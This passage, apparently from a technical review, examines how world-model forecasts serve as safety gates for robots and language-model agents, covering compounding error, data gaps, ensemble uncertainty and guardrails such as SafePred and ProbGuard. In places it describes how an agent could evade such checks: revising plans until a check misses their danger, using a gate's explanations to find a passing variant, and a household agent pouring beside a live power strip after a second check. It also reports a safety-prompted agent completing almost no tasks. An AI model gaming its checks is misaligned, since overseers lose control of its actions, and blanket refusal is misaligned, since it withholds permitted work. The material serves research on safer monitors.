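Suppose a world model assumes that the car from the last section brakes at 5.25 m/s², when it really brakes at 5. After the first tenth of a second, the predicted position is wrong by only about 1 mm, so the model would score very well on a test of one-step accuracy. But each prediction starts from the slightly wrong speed that the previous one produced, so the errors add up, and the model predicts that the car will stop from 20 m/s in 38.1 m instead of 40 m. A gate that uses this model lets the car get within 39 m of the edge before braking,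 and the car goes over at about 3 m/s.

This is compounding error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how fast it can grow. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. Each step stretches the error so far and adds a new one, so after $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

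For an error of 1 cm per step, the limits are:

| Stretch per step | 15 steps | 30 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 7.9 cm | 9.6 cm | 10 cm |
| $L = 1$ | 15 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |
| $L = 1.1$ | 32 cm | 1.6 m | 30 m |

A ball in a bowl has $L$ below 1, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. A pole balanced on its end has $L$ above 1. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) compared how the system, the data and the training affected prediction error on simulated and real machines. It found that the system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error, so a horizon that is reliable for one machine may be useless for another.

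Errors also depend on the model's design. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models over rollouts of increasing length. MoSim's error started fairly low but then grew exponentially. The other three models' errors changed much less, and the paper suggests that these models gradually lose information about the starting situation and rely on general regularities of motion instead. If so, their stability does not make them reliable for a safety check, because a forecast that no longer reflects the starting situation cannot show which action leads to the accident. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in world models that predict in text, where a false fact inserted into a predicted state persists as the model keeps using its own predictions as input.

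*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of four-rotor drones, isolates the error from this feedback by dividing the error of a rollout that runs on its own predictions by the error of one given the true history at every step. Over long horizons, this ratio was lower for a model that predicts latent states than for one that predicts physical states directly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

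A gate that runs at every step is partly protected from accumulating errors, because each check starts from a new observation and errors build up only over that check's horizon. The latent safety filters described earlier simulate just one step while the robot works, but they learned their values from many predictions inside the same model, so any errors in those predictions already affect the values.

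### Situations missing from the training data

A world model can be accurate on everything in its data and still fail on the action a gate has to check. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of safe world models that the gaps in the data often concern the consequences of actions. A dataset may contain thousands of images of a kitchen but no record of what happens when the robot pulls the tablecloth. Dangerous actions are especially likely to be missing, because the people who collect the data try to avoid accidents.

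Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* what can happen when there is a gap in the training data. Their simulated car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the data contain no case of the car entering the rectangle. When they simulated a drive into the rectangle, the model's next prediction placed the car in a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions may treat entering the rectangle as a way to reach safety.

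The false prediction also looks normal. Generative models tend to produce states that resemble their training data, even when their inputs don't, so a judge that examines only the predicted state has nothing unusual to detect. In an example from *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the predicted and actual rewards start 0.04 apart but are 1.30 apart by the last frame (1.64 versus 0.34).

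### When the deciding fact is not visible

Kim and colleagues put a pan of wax on a hotplate. More data would not have prevented the failure, because an ordinary camera hardly shows temperature. They call this an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether the situation is already unsafe. They measure it by how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. The ordinary camera removed 22%, and an infrared camera removed 80%.

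Ordinary accuracy scores partly hid this difference. A simple classifier got 87% of the labels right from the camera images, but most of the recorded moments were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, accuracy was 63% with camera images and 98% with infrared images, compared with 50% for guessing.

The camera-only filter failed mainly because it chose the wrong action. It often switched to the fallback policy before the wax overheated, but in 85% of trials the fallback left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded example, the model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, and a fallback trained on such predictions cannot learn that lifting helps.

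Kim and colleagues addressed this by using the infrared camera only during training. The model received ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using the ordinary camera alone. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but the ordinary images contained little information about temperature, so it could not determine precisely when lifting was needed. As a result, the robot lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

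In Kim and colleagues' second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill as it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand, which they call a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

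To account for this gap, they calibrated the gate's threshold on the 50 spills so that it would miss about 12% of such movements, much as Mootz and colleagues did with dangerous examples. The camera-only gate then had to block any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more, while the gate with touch could allow movements with a predicted risk of up to 24%.

| Gate | Full bottle: pours allowed | Empty bottle: pours blocked |
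|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Both gates now let through about the intended share of spills, but the camera-only gate blocked four out of five harmless pours. That is roughly what to expect if full and empty bottles look alike on camera, since a gate that allows 14% of pours from full bottles will then allow about the same share from empty ones. Here it allowed 18%. Calibration changed the balance between missed spills and blocked harmless pours, but only the touch sensor reduced mistakes overall.

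### Models that keep only what matters for reward

Sometimes the sensors record the deciding fact, but the model drops it. This is a particular risk with value-equivalent models, which predict only what the agent needs to choose rewarding actions. In MuZero, the best-known example, one network turns an observation into a latent state, another predicts the next latent state and reward for each action, and a third estimates a state's value and suggests moves. Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the values with later results, and the suggested moves with those the search preferred, but it never compares a latent state with the real situation.

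Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers. On some days a child has left a toy in the corridor, and the robot can drive over it without slowing down. The rewards, values and best moves are the same with or without the toy, so nothing in training makes the model represent it. The search can then be excellent at delivering parcels even though a judge that reads its latent states cannot tell that the toy is there. Wang and colleagues point out this risk for models that only have to predict reward.

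Designers can also train the model to predict the safety cost, but it may still leave out any harm that they forgot to include. They can also train it to reproduce whole images, as SafeDreamer does. However, a moving background can take up much of the model's capacity while a small hazard covers only a few pixels, and some harms don't appear in any image.

Researchers can still inspect a value-equivalent model's latent states, predicted rewards and ranked moves. According to the survey, however, there is no tested link between these and any particular physical hazard.

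### Why searching makes errors worse

Suppose a check misses 2% of unsafe plans, and an agent submits 100 unsafe plans. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

For ten unsafe plans, the chance that the check misses at least one is 18%. To keep that chance at 1% for 100 unsafe plans, the check could miss only about one in 10,000.

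In practice the misses are rarely independent. The plans in a search often differ only slightly, and a check that overlooks glass in one will overlook it in all of them. If the 100 plans consist of ten groups of near-copies, and the check catches or misses each group as a whole, there are only ten independent tries, and the probability that at least one unsafe plan passes falls to 18%. If the check catches or misses all 100 together, it is 2%. The average number of unsafe plans that pass is two in every case, so this kind of dependence makes failures rarer but leaves the agent more unsafe plans to choose from when one occurs.

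Variety among the plans makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass the check. If a search deliberately spreads its 100 plans over every kind of unsafe plan, and the check misses 2% of those kinds, at least one unsafe plan is certain to pass.

A more serious problem is that the 2% figure describes unsafe plans picked at random, whereas a search favours plans with good predicted outcomes, including those whose dangers the model underestimates. If the check misses 10% of the unsafe plans that the search submits, the probability that at least one of 100 passes is above 99.99%, again assuming independence. An agent that can revise rejected plans can also keep adjusting a plan until the check misses its dangers. The average miss rate then hardly matters, because the outcome depends on whether the agent can find any unsafe plan that passes.

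The model can overrate the chosen plan even when its errors average zero. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The plan with the highest estimate is then overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10 plans the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Likewise, a planner that looks for the lowest predicted cost tends to choose a plan whose cost is underestimated. Wang and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for the plans the planner selects.

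A gate that uses the same world model as the planner repeats the planner's mistake, so the survey recommends that the layers of a safety system rely on partly independent observations and models. Limiting how many plans an agent may submit would also help, as would treating repeated rejections as a reason to stop.

### Disagreement as a warning

A single network returns a prediction whether or not its training data covered the situation. An ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, can give some warning that the data didn't cover it. The networks learn to make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions tend to differ where there is none.

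Networks can also be unsure because the outcome really is random. Seo and colleagues separate the two with the formula

$$u = H(\text{average of the predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their average is just as spread out as each prediction, and $u$ is zero. If half the networks are certain of heads and the other half are certain of tails, the average is spread out but the individual predictions are not, so $u$ is large. Only the second case indicates a lack of knowledge.

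The filter then needs a threshold $\epsilon$ for how much disagreement is too much. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal calibration. They measure the disagreement on familiar trajectories kept out of training and choose $\epsilon$ so that only a small, preset share of them would exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, because nobody has a sample of those dangers. The thresholds for the rice bottle came from examples of spills, so they do limit missed spills.

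Finally, the filter treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe. It replaces the safety margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer return to familiar ground.

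In one test, a filter trained on 1,000 safe drives and no failures correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it correctly classified to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states it correctly classified to 85%. A version that checked only for unusual predicted states recognised 56% of the unsafe ones, because predictions from unfamiliar situations often look familiar.

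### What the warning costs

Seo and colleagues also had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Pessimistic training, no uncertainty estimate (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
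| Disagreement between average predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Disagreement with randomness removed | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter in the last row halved the failures compared with no filter and had the highest rate of safe success, but it overrode five times as many actions as the plain latent filter and left more attempts unfinished. The paper does not report how many of those actions would have been safe, so the unfinished attempts are only a rough measure of over-blocking. The filter in the row above was slightly safer, but it treated some ordinary randomness as ignorance and completed fewer tasks than the arm did with no filter. General pessimism did worst because it overrode more than half of the actions and prevented no failures.

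One attempt in five still failed with the best filter. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong even in familiar situations, where an ensemble does not detect the error because its members were all trained on the same data. An ensemble would not solve the rice bottle problem either. Without a touch sensor, its members could all correctly predict that the bottle may be full or empty, and the formula would exclude that uncertainty as chance.

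The number of models an ensemble needs depends on its use. Liu and colleagues found that five were enough to flag unreliable single steps and that adding more helped little. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls ensembles of about five inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100.

Liu and colleagues use disagreement between the networks to improve training rather than to block actions. Disagreement normally rises with each imagined step, so they compare each state's disagreement with the usual level at that step. They flag a state if it exceeds that level by two standard deviations, and they discard a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Unlike Seo and colleagues, who use the same signal in the opposite way, they also give the agent a bonus for visiting places where the networks disagree, because it can learn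 most there.

In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 375 for plain DreamerV3 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 m to 502 m. It also raised the crash intensity by a quarter, from 2,449 to 3,064, so the more reliable predictions did not make the agent drive more safely. The paper does not discuss this increase. If the crash figure is a total for the whole drive, the intensity per metre barely changed.

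### How well these errors can be measured

The survey by Wang and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, sorts the evidence into four levels: whether the predictions are accurate, whether errors change which plan the agent chooses, what happens when the agent acts, and whether the system stays safe over months of monitoring and updates. Good results at one level do not show that the system will do well at the next. In one study the survey cites, for example, a model's one-step accuracy did not reliably track how well the agent performed with it.

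The survey finds that most studies cover one level and leave out the links between levels. Tests of prediction often don't show which error changed a plan, and tests of behaviour record a collision but not the prediction that led to it. No benchmark in the survey combines measures of the accuracy of the model's internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery after updates.

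To connect predictions with decisions, Wang and colleagues propose running the same set of plans from the same starting point in both the world model and an independent simulator. The comparison would show how often the model rates an unsafe plan as safe and how much worse its chosen plan is than the best one in the set. It would miss any safe plan outside the set. The survey presents this test as a recommendation that researchers have yet to validate.

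Rare accidents are hard to measure. The infrared camera had a perfect record over 20 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from 80% to 100%. A check that fails once in a thousand uses would look perfect in almost any robot experiment described so far. Updating the model can also invalidate the old thresholds, and few studies test a system through several updates in a row.

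These measurements also assume that nobody is causing the errors on purpose. An attacker who can alter the training data, the sensor readings or the model could make the model fail in chosen situations while its accuracy on ordinary tests stays high. The survey therefore treats tests against random faults as a separate kind of evidence from tests against an attacker who knows the defence.

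## Predicting consequences for language-model agents

A language-model agent that uses a computer works mostly with text, such as web pages, files and command output, so a second language model can serve as its world model. The designers give this model the current situation and the proposed action and ask it to predict the consequences. Its training text described most common commands and buttons, so the designers don't have to write an abstraction or record thousands of transitions first. However, its prediction may be wrong for the particular computer the agent is using.

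*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harm that such a forecast could catch. An agent setting up a Python project tries to change the Python version in the computer's base environment. This would get the project running, so the action would pass a check of its immediate result. But package managers and other services on the computer depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system.

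### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred is a predictive guardrail, which means that it forecasts what an action would lead to and judges the forecast. Its world model is a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains the user's task, the proposed action, a text description of the screen, up to seven recent steps, the agent's plan and written reasoning, and a list of safety rules. Another language model extracts the rules from safety documents beforehand, and the designers add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. The check then has five steps:

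1. The world model describes what the action would change on the screen.
2. It summarises the later effects, such as whether the action would bring the task closer to completion, create an obstacle, do something irreversible or lead away from the user's goal.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break and explains why.
4. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
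5. Otherwise, the world model writes some advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The summary in step 2 replaces a multi-step rollout. Chen and colleagues argue that imagined screens drift from the real ones, and that an attacker can add something to a page at any time, which no rollout would predict. A summary avoids the drift but leaves the judge no intermediate states to examine.

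The forecast is sometimes more about what the agent will do than how the computer will respond. In one case, when the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights, the world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password" at the prompt, where logs or scripts could expose it. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to type the password.

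Chen and colleagues assume the agent is not malicious. They consider risks from misleading or hostile content in the environment and from the agent's own poor reasoning. Under that assumption, it makes sense to use the agent's plan as evidence, tell the agent why an action failed the check, and let it try again. A malicious agent could write a harmless-looking plan and use each explanation to help it find a version of the action that passes.

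### What SafePred's results show

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. WASP contains web tasks with prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants where the agent will read them. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks, some with prompt injections and others in which the agent's own mistakes could cause harm. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt and with HarmonyGuard, which judges each action from the current situation and gives feedback.

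| Measure | No guardrail | Safety prompt | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the rules | 87% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22% | 16% | 24% | 35% |
| WASP: followed the rules | 54.8% | 77.4% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 54.8% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent safer and more useful, but most of this improvement is not evidence about delayed harm. The largest gains are on WASP, and the paper classes all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks. Chen and colleagues list 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 with the safety prompt, but then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, which appears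 to repeat the figure for the whole benchmark. The paper's other figures imply about 25%, compared with 23% without a guardrail.

The forecasts also barely helped SafePred identify unsafe steps. When each guardrail labelled the steps of recorded WASP runs, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's advice and revised plans may therefore account for much of its lead in completed tasks.

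These results depended on a strong world model. With weaker ones, the agent followed the rules in 92% to 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19% to 24%, about as many as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that the weaker models often treated reasonable exploration as a serious risk. Even with the strong model, each task used 1.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) and took three times as long. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms, which makes the main advantage of a predictive guardrail hard to measure.

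### Other ways to forecast harm

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. It first screens the user's request. Then, before each tap or swipe, it predicts the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and ends the task if the label is unsafe. After training, its world model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 70% for the model it was built from and 83% for people.

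The tests covered 150 high-risk tasks, which the agent should refuse, and 100 low-risk ones. The paper combines the results into weighted scores, from which we can calculate the approximate underlying rates.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with | Low-risk tasks refused, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43%, 13% | 42%, 34% | 0%, 17% |
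| GPT-5.1 | 37%, 13% | 92%, 65% | 1%, 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46%, 16% | 93%, 69% | 0%, 26% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but it also made the two stronger agents fail more than a quarter of the harmless tasks they had been completing. A score that gives safety four times the weight of usefulness still rises for all three agents, but with equal weights it falls for GPT-5.1.

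In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that looks further ahead. It reads the run so far, writes a summary of how the rest will probably unfold, and judges safety from both. A language model prepared the training data by cutting simulated runs at important decisions and labelling them. The reward for each summary depended equally on how well it matched the actual continuation and on whether it led the guard to the right verdict. Averaged over four benchmarks, the guard reduced the share of tests in which an attack succeeded or the agent acted unsafely from 39.7% to 7.1%. Only one of the benchmarks also measured performance on ordinary tasks, and the agent completed 68% of those 97 tasks with or without the guard.

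*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, bases its forecasts on records of past runs instead of using a language model to make them. Designers choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one combination of these facts to another. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

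Suppose an agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. In past runs, agents in this state returned at the next step 70% of the time, stayed away 20% of the time and caused a fire 10% of the time. The probability of a fire before the agent returns is then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.7} = 12.5\%$$

If the designers require a 90% probability of staying safe, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen. In household tasks, giving the agent a new prompt at this point cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of task completion. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving tests, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

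These guardrails make different assumptions about what the agent will do next. SafePred uses the agent's written plan. The JANUS guard learned from simulated runs how agents tend to continue. ProbGuard relies on how agents behaved in the past, so its probabilities become unreliable if the agent starts to behave differently. SeerGuard largely avoids such assumptions by predicting only the next screen. The control-theoretic approach of Bajcsy and Fisac would check whether the agent still has some safe continuation, which doesn't require guessing what it intends.

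### Offering the forecast as advice

Zhao and colleagues tested three things that a guardrail's overall results can hide: how much influence the forecast has on the agent, whether the forecast is accurate, and whether its content affects what the agent does. They ran four language models on digital workflows, such as filing reports and publishing documents, and on simulated household tasks. In the main tests, each model both chose the actions and made the forecasts.

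Safety adherence in the digital workflows is scored from 0 to 100, and the score falls when the agent oversteps its limits on tools, resources or the sharing of information. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 without forecasts and 73.4 when it could request forecasts and decide what to do with them. Its score also fell when other models supplied the forecasts, from 78.8 to 72.9 in one comparison and from 77.4 to 72.6 in another. For the other three agents, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.6.

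One reason is that the agents often did not request a forecast. They requested at least one in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows and in at most 16% of the household tasks. When they did request one during a digital workflow, they changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded correction rate for unsafe actions never exceeded 20%.

Some agents also treated a forecast of no risk as permission to go ahead. In one case, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report, because filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a violation of a rule about access to other cases. An inaccurate forecast can cause harm even when the agent is free to ignore it, because it may replace a check the agent would otherwise have made.

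Better forecasts would not necessarily make agents act better. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, on games, navigation and robot tasks, and let them try out actions in a simulator before acting. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the models still did worse on average when they had access to it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and the Llama models, which used it most, benefited little.

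Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor decisions about when to simulate, how to interpret the result and how to act on it. They measured task success rather than safety, and they tested models that are no longer current. But the newer agents studied by Zhao and colleagues also seldom asked for forecasts in the household tasks.

### Making the forecast a gate

With a gate, the agent can't choose whether to ask for a forecast. The table compares results in the digital workflows without forecasts and with the gate that Zhao and colleagues tested, which also checks revised actions. Task completion is also scored from 0 to 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

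| Agent | Safety adherence, no forecast | Safety adherence, gate | Task completion, no forecast | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety adherence for every agent, by 6.7 points on average. Qwen and GLM gained the most, but they differed greatly in how much completed work they lost. The increase for Gemini may be due to chance, because Qwen's score without forecasts varied by two points across three comparisons.

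The gate did not reliably help in the household tasks. The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent both completed and demonstrably carried out safely. With the gate, this share rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and fell by less than two percentage points for the other two agents. Small differences are weak evidence here, because GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it had the option of asking for forecasts, even though it never asked for one. That drop must come from random variation or from the mere mention of the tool.

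The gate also increased token use. Averaged over the agents, a digital workflow took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. A household task took 3.2 times as many. Each check repeats much of the history and the rules, and each rejection leads to another proposal and another check.

Repeated checks can also weaken the gate, as happened in one household task. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. The agent poured with the strip still live, and the task failed both its safety check and its final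 goal check.

### Risks several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the accuracy of the forecasts separately on recorded runs. They gave seven models the first part of a run and the next proposed action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would be risky. The later action could be up to the sixth in the digital workflows and the third in the household tasks.

The most important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags. For several models, recall dropped markedly after the first action, even though accuracy stayed fairly stable. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only 3 of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 93% but its recall is 30%.

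The decline was not universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged a later action directly instead of predicting the steps in between. Some models did better on the third household action than on the second.

Forecasting is difficult partly because the forecaster has to predict the agent as well as the computer. To judge the fourth action, it must guess from the history what the agent will do first. A forecast can be right about the consequences of every action it considers and still fail because the agent chose different actions.

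### High safety scores from doing very little

In another test, Zhao and colleagues changed the forecasts on purpose to find out whether their content mattered. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows:

| What the gate and the agent received | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
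| Fully inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a real trial in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The irrelevant explanation was ordinary text unrelated to the action, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Safety adherence rose slightly, but task completion fell by more than ten points. This is probably because the gate could still block risky actions using the original verdict on their risk, but the agent no longer received useful advice on how to finish the task safely. The result suggests that the agent did not need the explanation to stay within the rules, but it does not show that the forecast itself was useless.

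Full inversion changed the verdict as well, so the gate blocked actions with a forecast of no risk and allowed those with a forecast of harm. Safety adherence was the highest of the five conditions, even though we might expect such a gate to allow many violations.

Suppose an agent has to open a customer's file, write a summary and send it, and the only risk is sending it to the wrong person. An inverted gate would allow the dangerous email, but it blocks the harmless step of opening the file. The agent never gets as far as the email, so it breaks no rules but doesn't complete the task. With inverted forecasts, Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety adherence, as would an agent that did nothing, and 4.7 for task completion.

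The same problem can affect any guardrail that designers judge mainly by violations. In SafePred's comparison, an agent given a safety prompt complied perfectly on the 44 long-term tasks but completed only one. In the JANUS experiments, putting more weight on the verdict during training halved the average rate of successful attacks to 3.4%, but cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 68% to 46%. A better measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule, which Chen and colleagues report. The digital workflow scores do not provide it, because they average safety and completion separately.

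### When the forecast is a real result

In the sandbox test, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment instead of forecasting its outcome, and gave the observed result to the gate. This removes prediction errors about the action's immediate effect.

Giving the agents real results instead of forecasts substantially improved safety adherence for only one of the three, Gemini, whose score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Its task completion also rose slightly, from 88.2 to 89.7. Safety adherence was about the same with real results as with forecasts for Qwen (84.7 and 85.1) and GLM (73.8 and 74.5).

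Violations still occurred with all three. A trial of a single action shows only its immediate result, and an action that passes can still lead to a later violation, like the car that is still on the road after accelerating but can no longer stop. The trial also applies only the safety checks available at that point, which may not cover everything the benchmark counts as a violation. Even a perfect world model would therefore not be enough if the check covered only one step or used incomplete rules.

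### How the designers of guardrails could reply

In the digital workflows, a gate improved safety adherence for all four agents but lowered task completion by an average of 3.6 points. That trade-off would be worthwhile for many uses. The household results are less favourable, but only two of the four changes were larger than the unexplained drop for GPT-5.6-Terra.

They could also object to how Zhao and colleagues scored the longer forecasts. If a model predicts that the third action will be harmful and the harm comes with the fourth, the test counts both a false alarm and a missed risk. But a gate that stopped the agent at the first action would have been right whether the harm came with the third action or the fourth. SafePred and the JANUS guard forecast whether harm will follow later in the run, which is easier to predict than the exact step and often more useful to know.

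Another reply is that the online tests used general language models as forecasters, whereas SeerGuard and the JANUS guard use models trained for the purpose. A small trained model can also reduce the time spent on checking. SeerGuard's action check takes about 1.7 seconds per step, but Qwen3-VL finished its tasks slightly sooner on average with SeerGuard than without it, partly because SeerGuard ended some of them early.

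Xiong and colleagues also provide evidence that the content of a forecast can matter. Across three benchmarks, their guard let through 7.2% of attacks or unsafe actions. Without the forecast, it let through 12.3%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 68% to 56%. With a summary of what actually happened later in the run instead of a forecast, it let through 5.2%. The comparison without a forecast is not entirely fair, because the guard had been trained with one, but a guard trained without any forecasting let through even more, at 14.9%.

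The result with the true summary is harder to interpret because a description of how the harm unfolds nearly reveals the verdict. A stronger test would give the trained guard a false but plausible summary. If its verdicts followed the false summary, the forecast would be shaping its decisions, and an attacker who could influence the forecast could also influence those decisions. If its verdicts stayed the same, the guard would be relying mainly on the run so far, and the forecast would add computation without much protection.

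## What an agent's recorded plan says about its next actions

A guardrail for a language-model agent has to predict what the agent will do after the action under review. Some agents try out their next moves in a world model before acting, and a plan-reading check could inspect the record this leaves. The check works only if the record shows what the agent will do. Two studies by Stephen Chung and co-workers address this question using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

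### Thinker's imaginary steps

MuZero searches with a procedure that its designers wrote, while *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent learn how to search. The agent acts in stages of $K$ steps. With $K = 20$, it takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model and then one real step.

At each imaginary step, the agent picks a move and the model predicts the resulting board. The agent then either continues from that board or resets to the real one. The program forces a reset after five moves because deeper predictions may be unreliable. A stage therefore fits three full rollouts and most of a fourth, or more if the agent resets early.

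The agent also receives a summary of fewer than 100 numbers. For each possible next move, it includes how often the agent has tried that move and the average and best return of the rollouts that began with it. The return of a rollout of $n$ moves is

$$g = \gamma \hat{r}_1 + \gamma^2 \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat{r}_n + \gamma^{n+1} \hat{v}_n$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted reward for move $i$, $\hat{v}_n$ is the estimated value of the final board, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

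Only real steps earn reward, so imagining a solved puzzle earns nothing. *Thinker* also describes an optional bonus for imagining good plans, which made little difference. The designers did not use this bonus to train real moves, because an agent could then collect it by standing still and repeatedly imagining a good plan. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory that an agent would learn to take unrewarded steps because they can improve its policy for the situation it is in.

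After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5% of puzzles. The same training algorithm without the world model reached 56.7%. When the designers replaced the agent's imaginary moves with random ones, performance fell sharply, so the agent's choice of what to imagine affects its real moves.

Chung and colleagues present interpretability as an advantage of the design, because people can view the agent's plan before it is carried out. In their main example, the agent imagines four rollouts in which it pushes different boxes towards targets. It then follows the third, which had a high predicted return, for the next five real moves.

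### What the record leaves open

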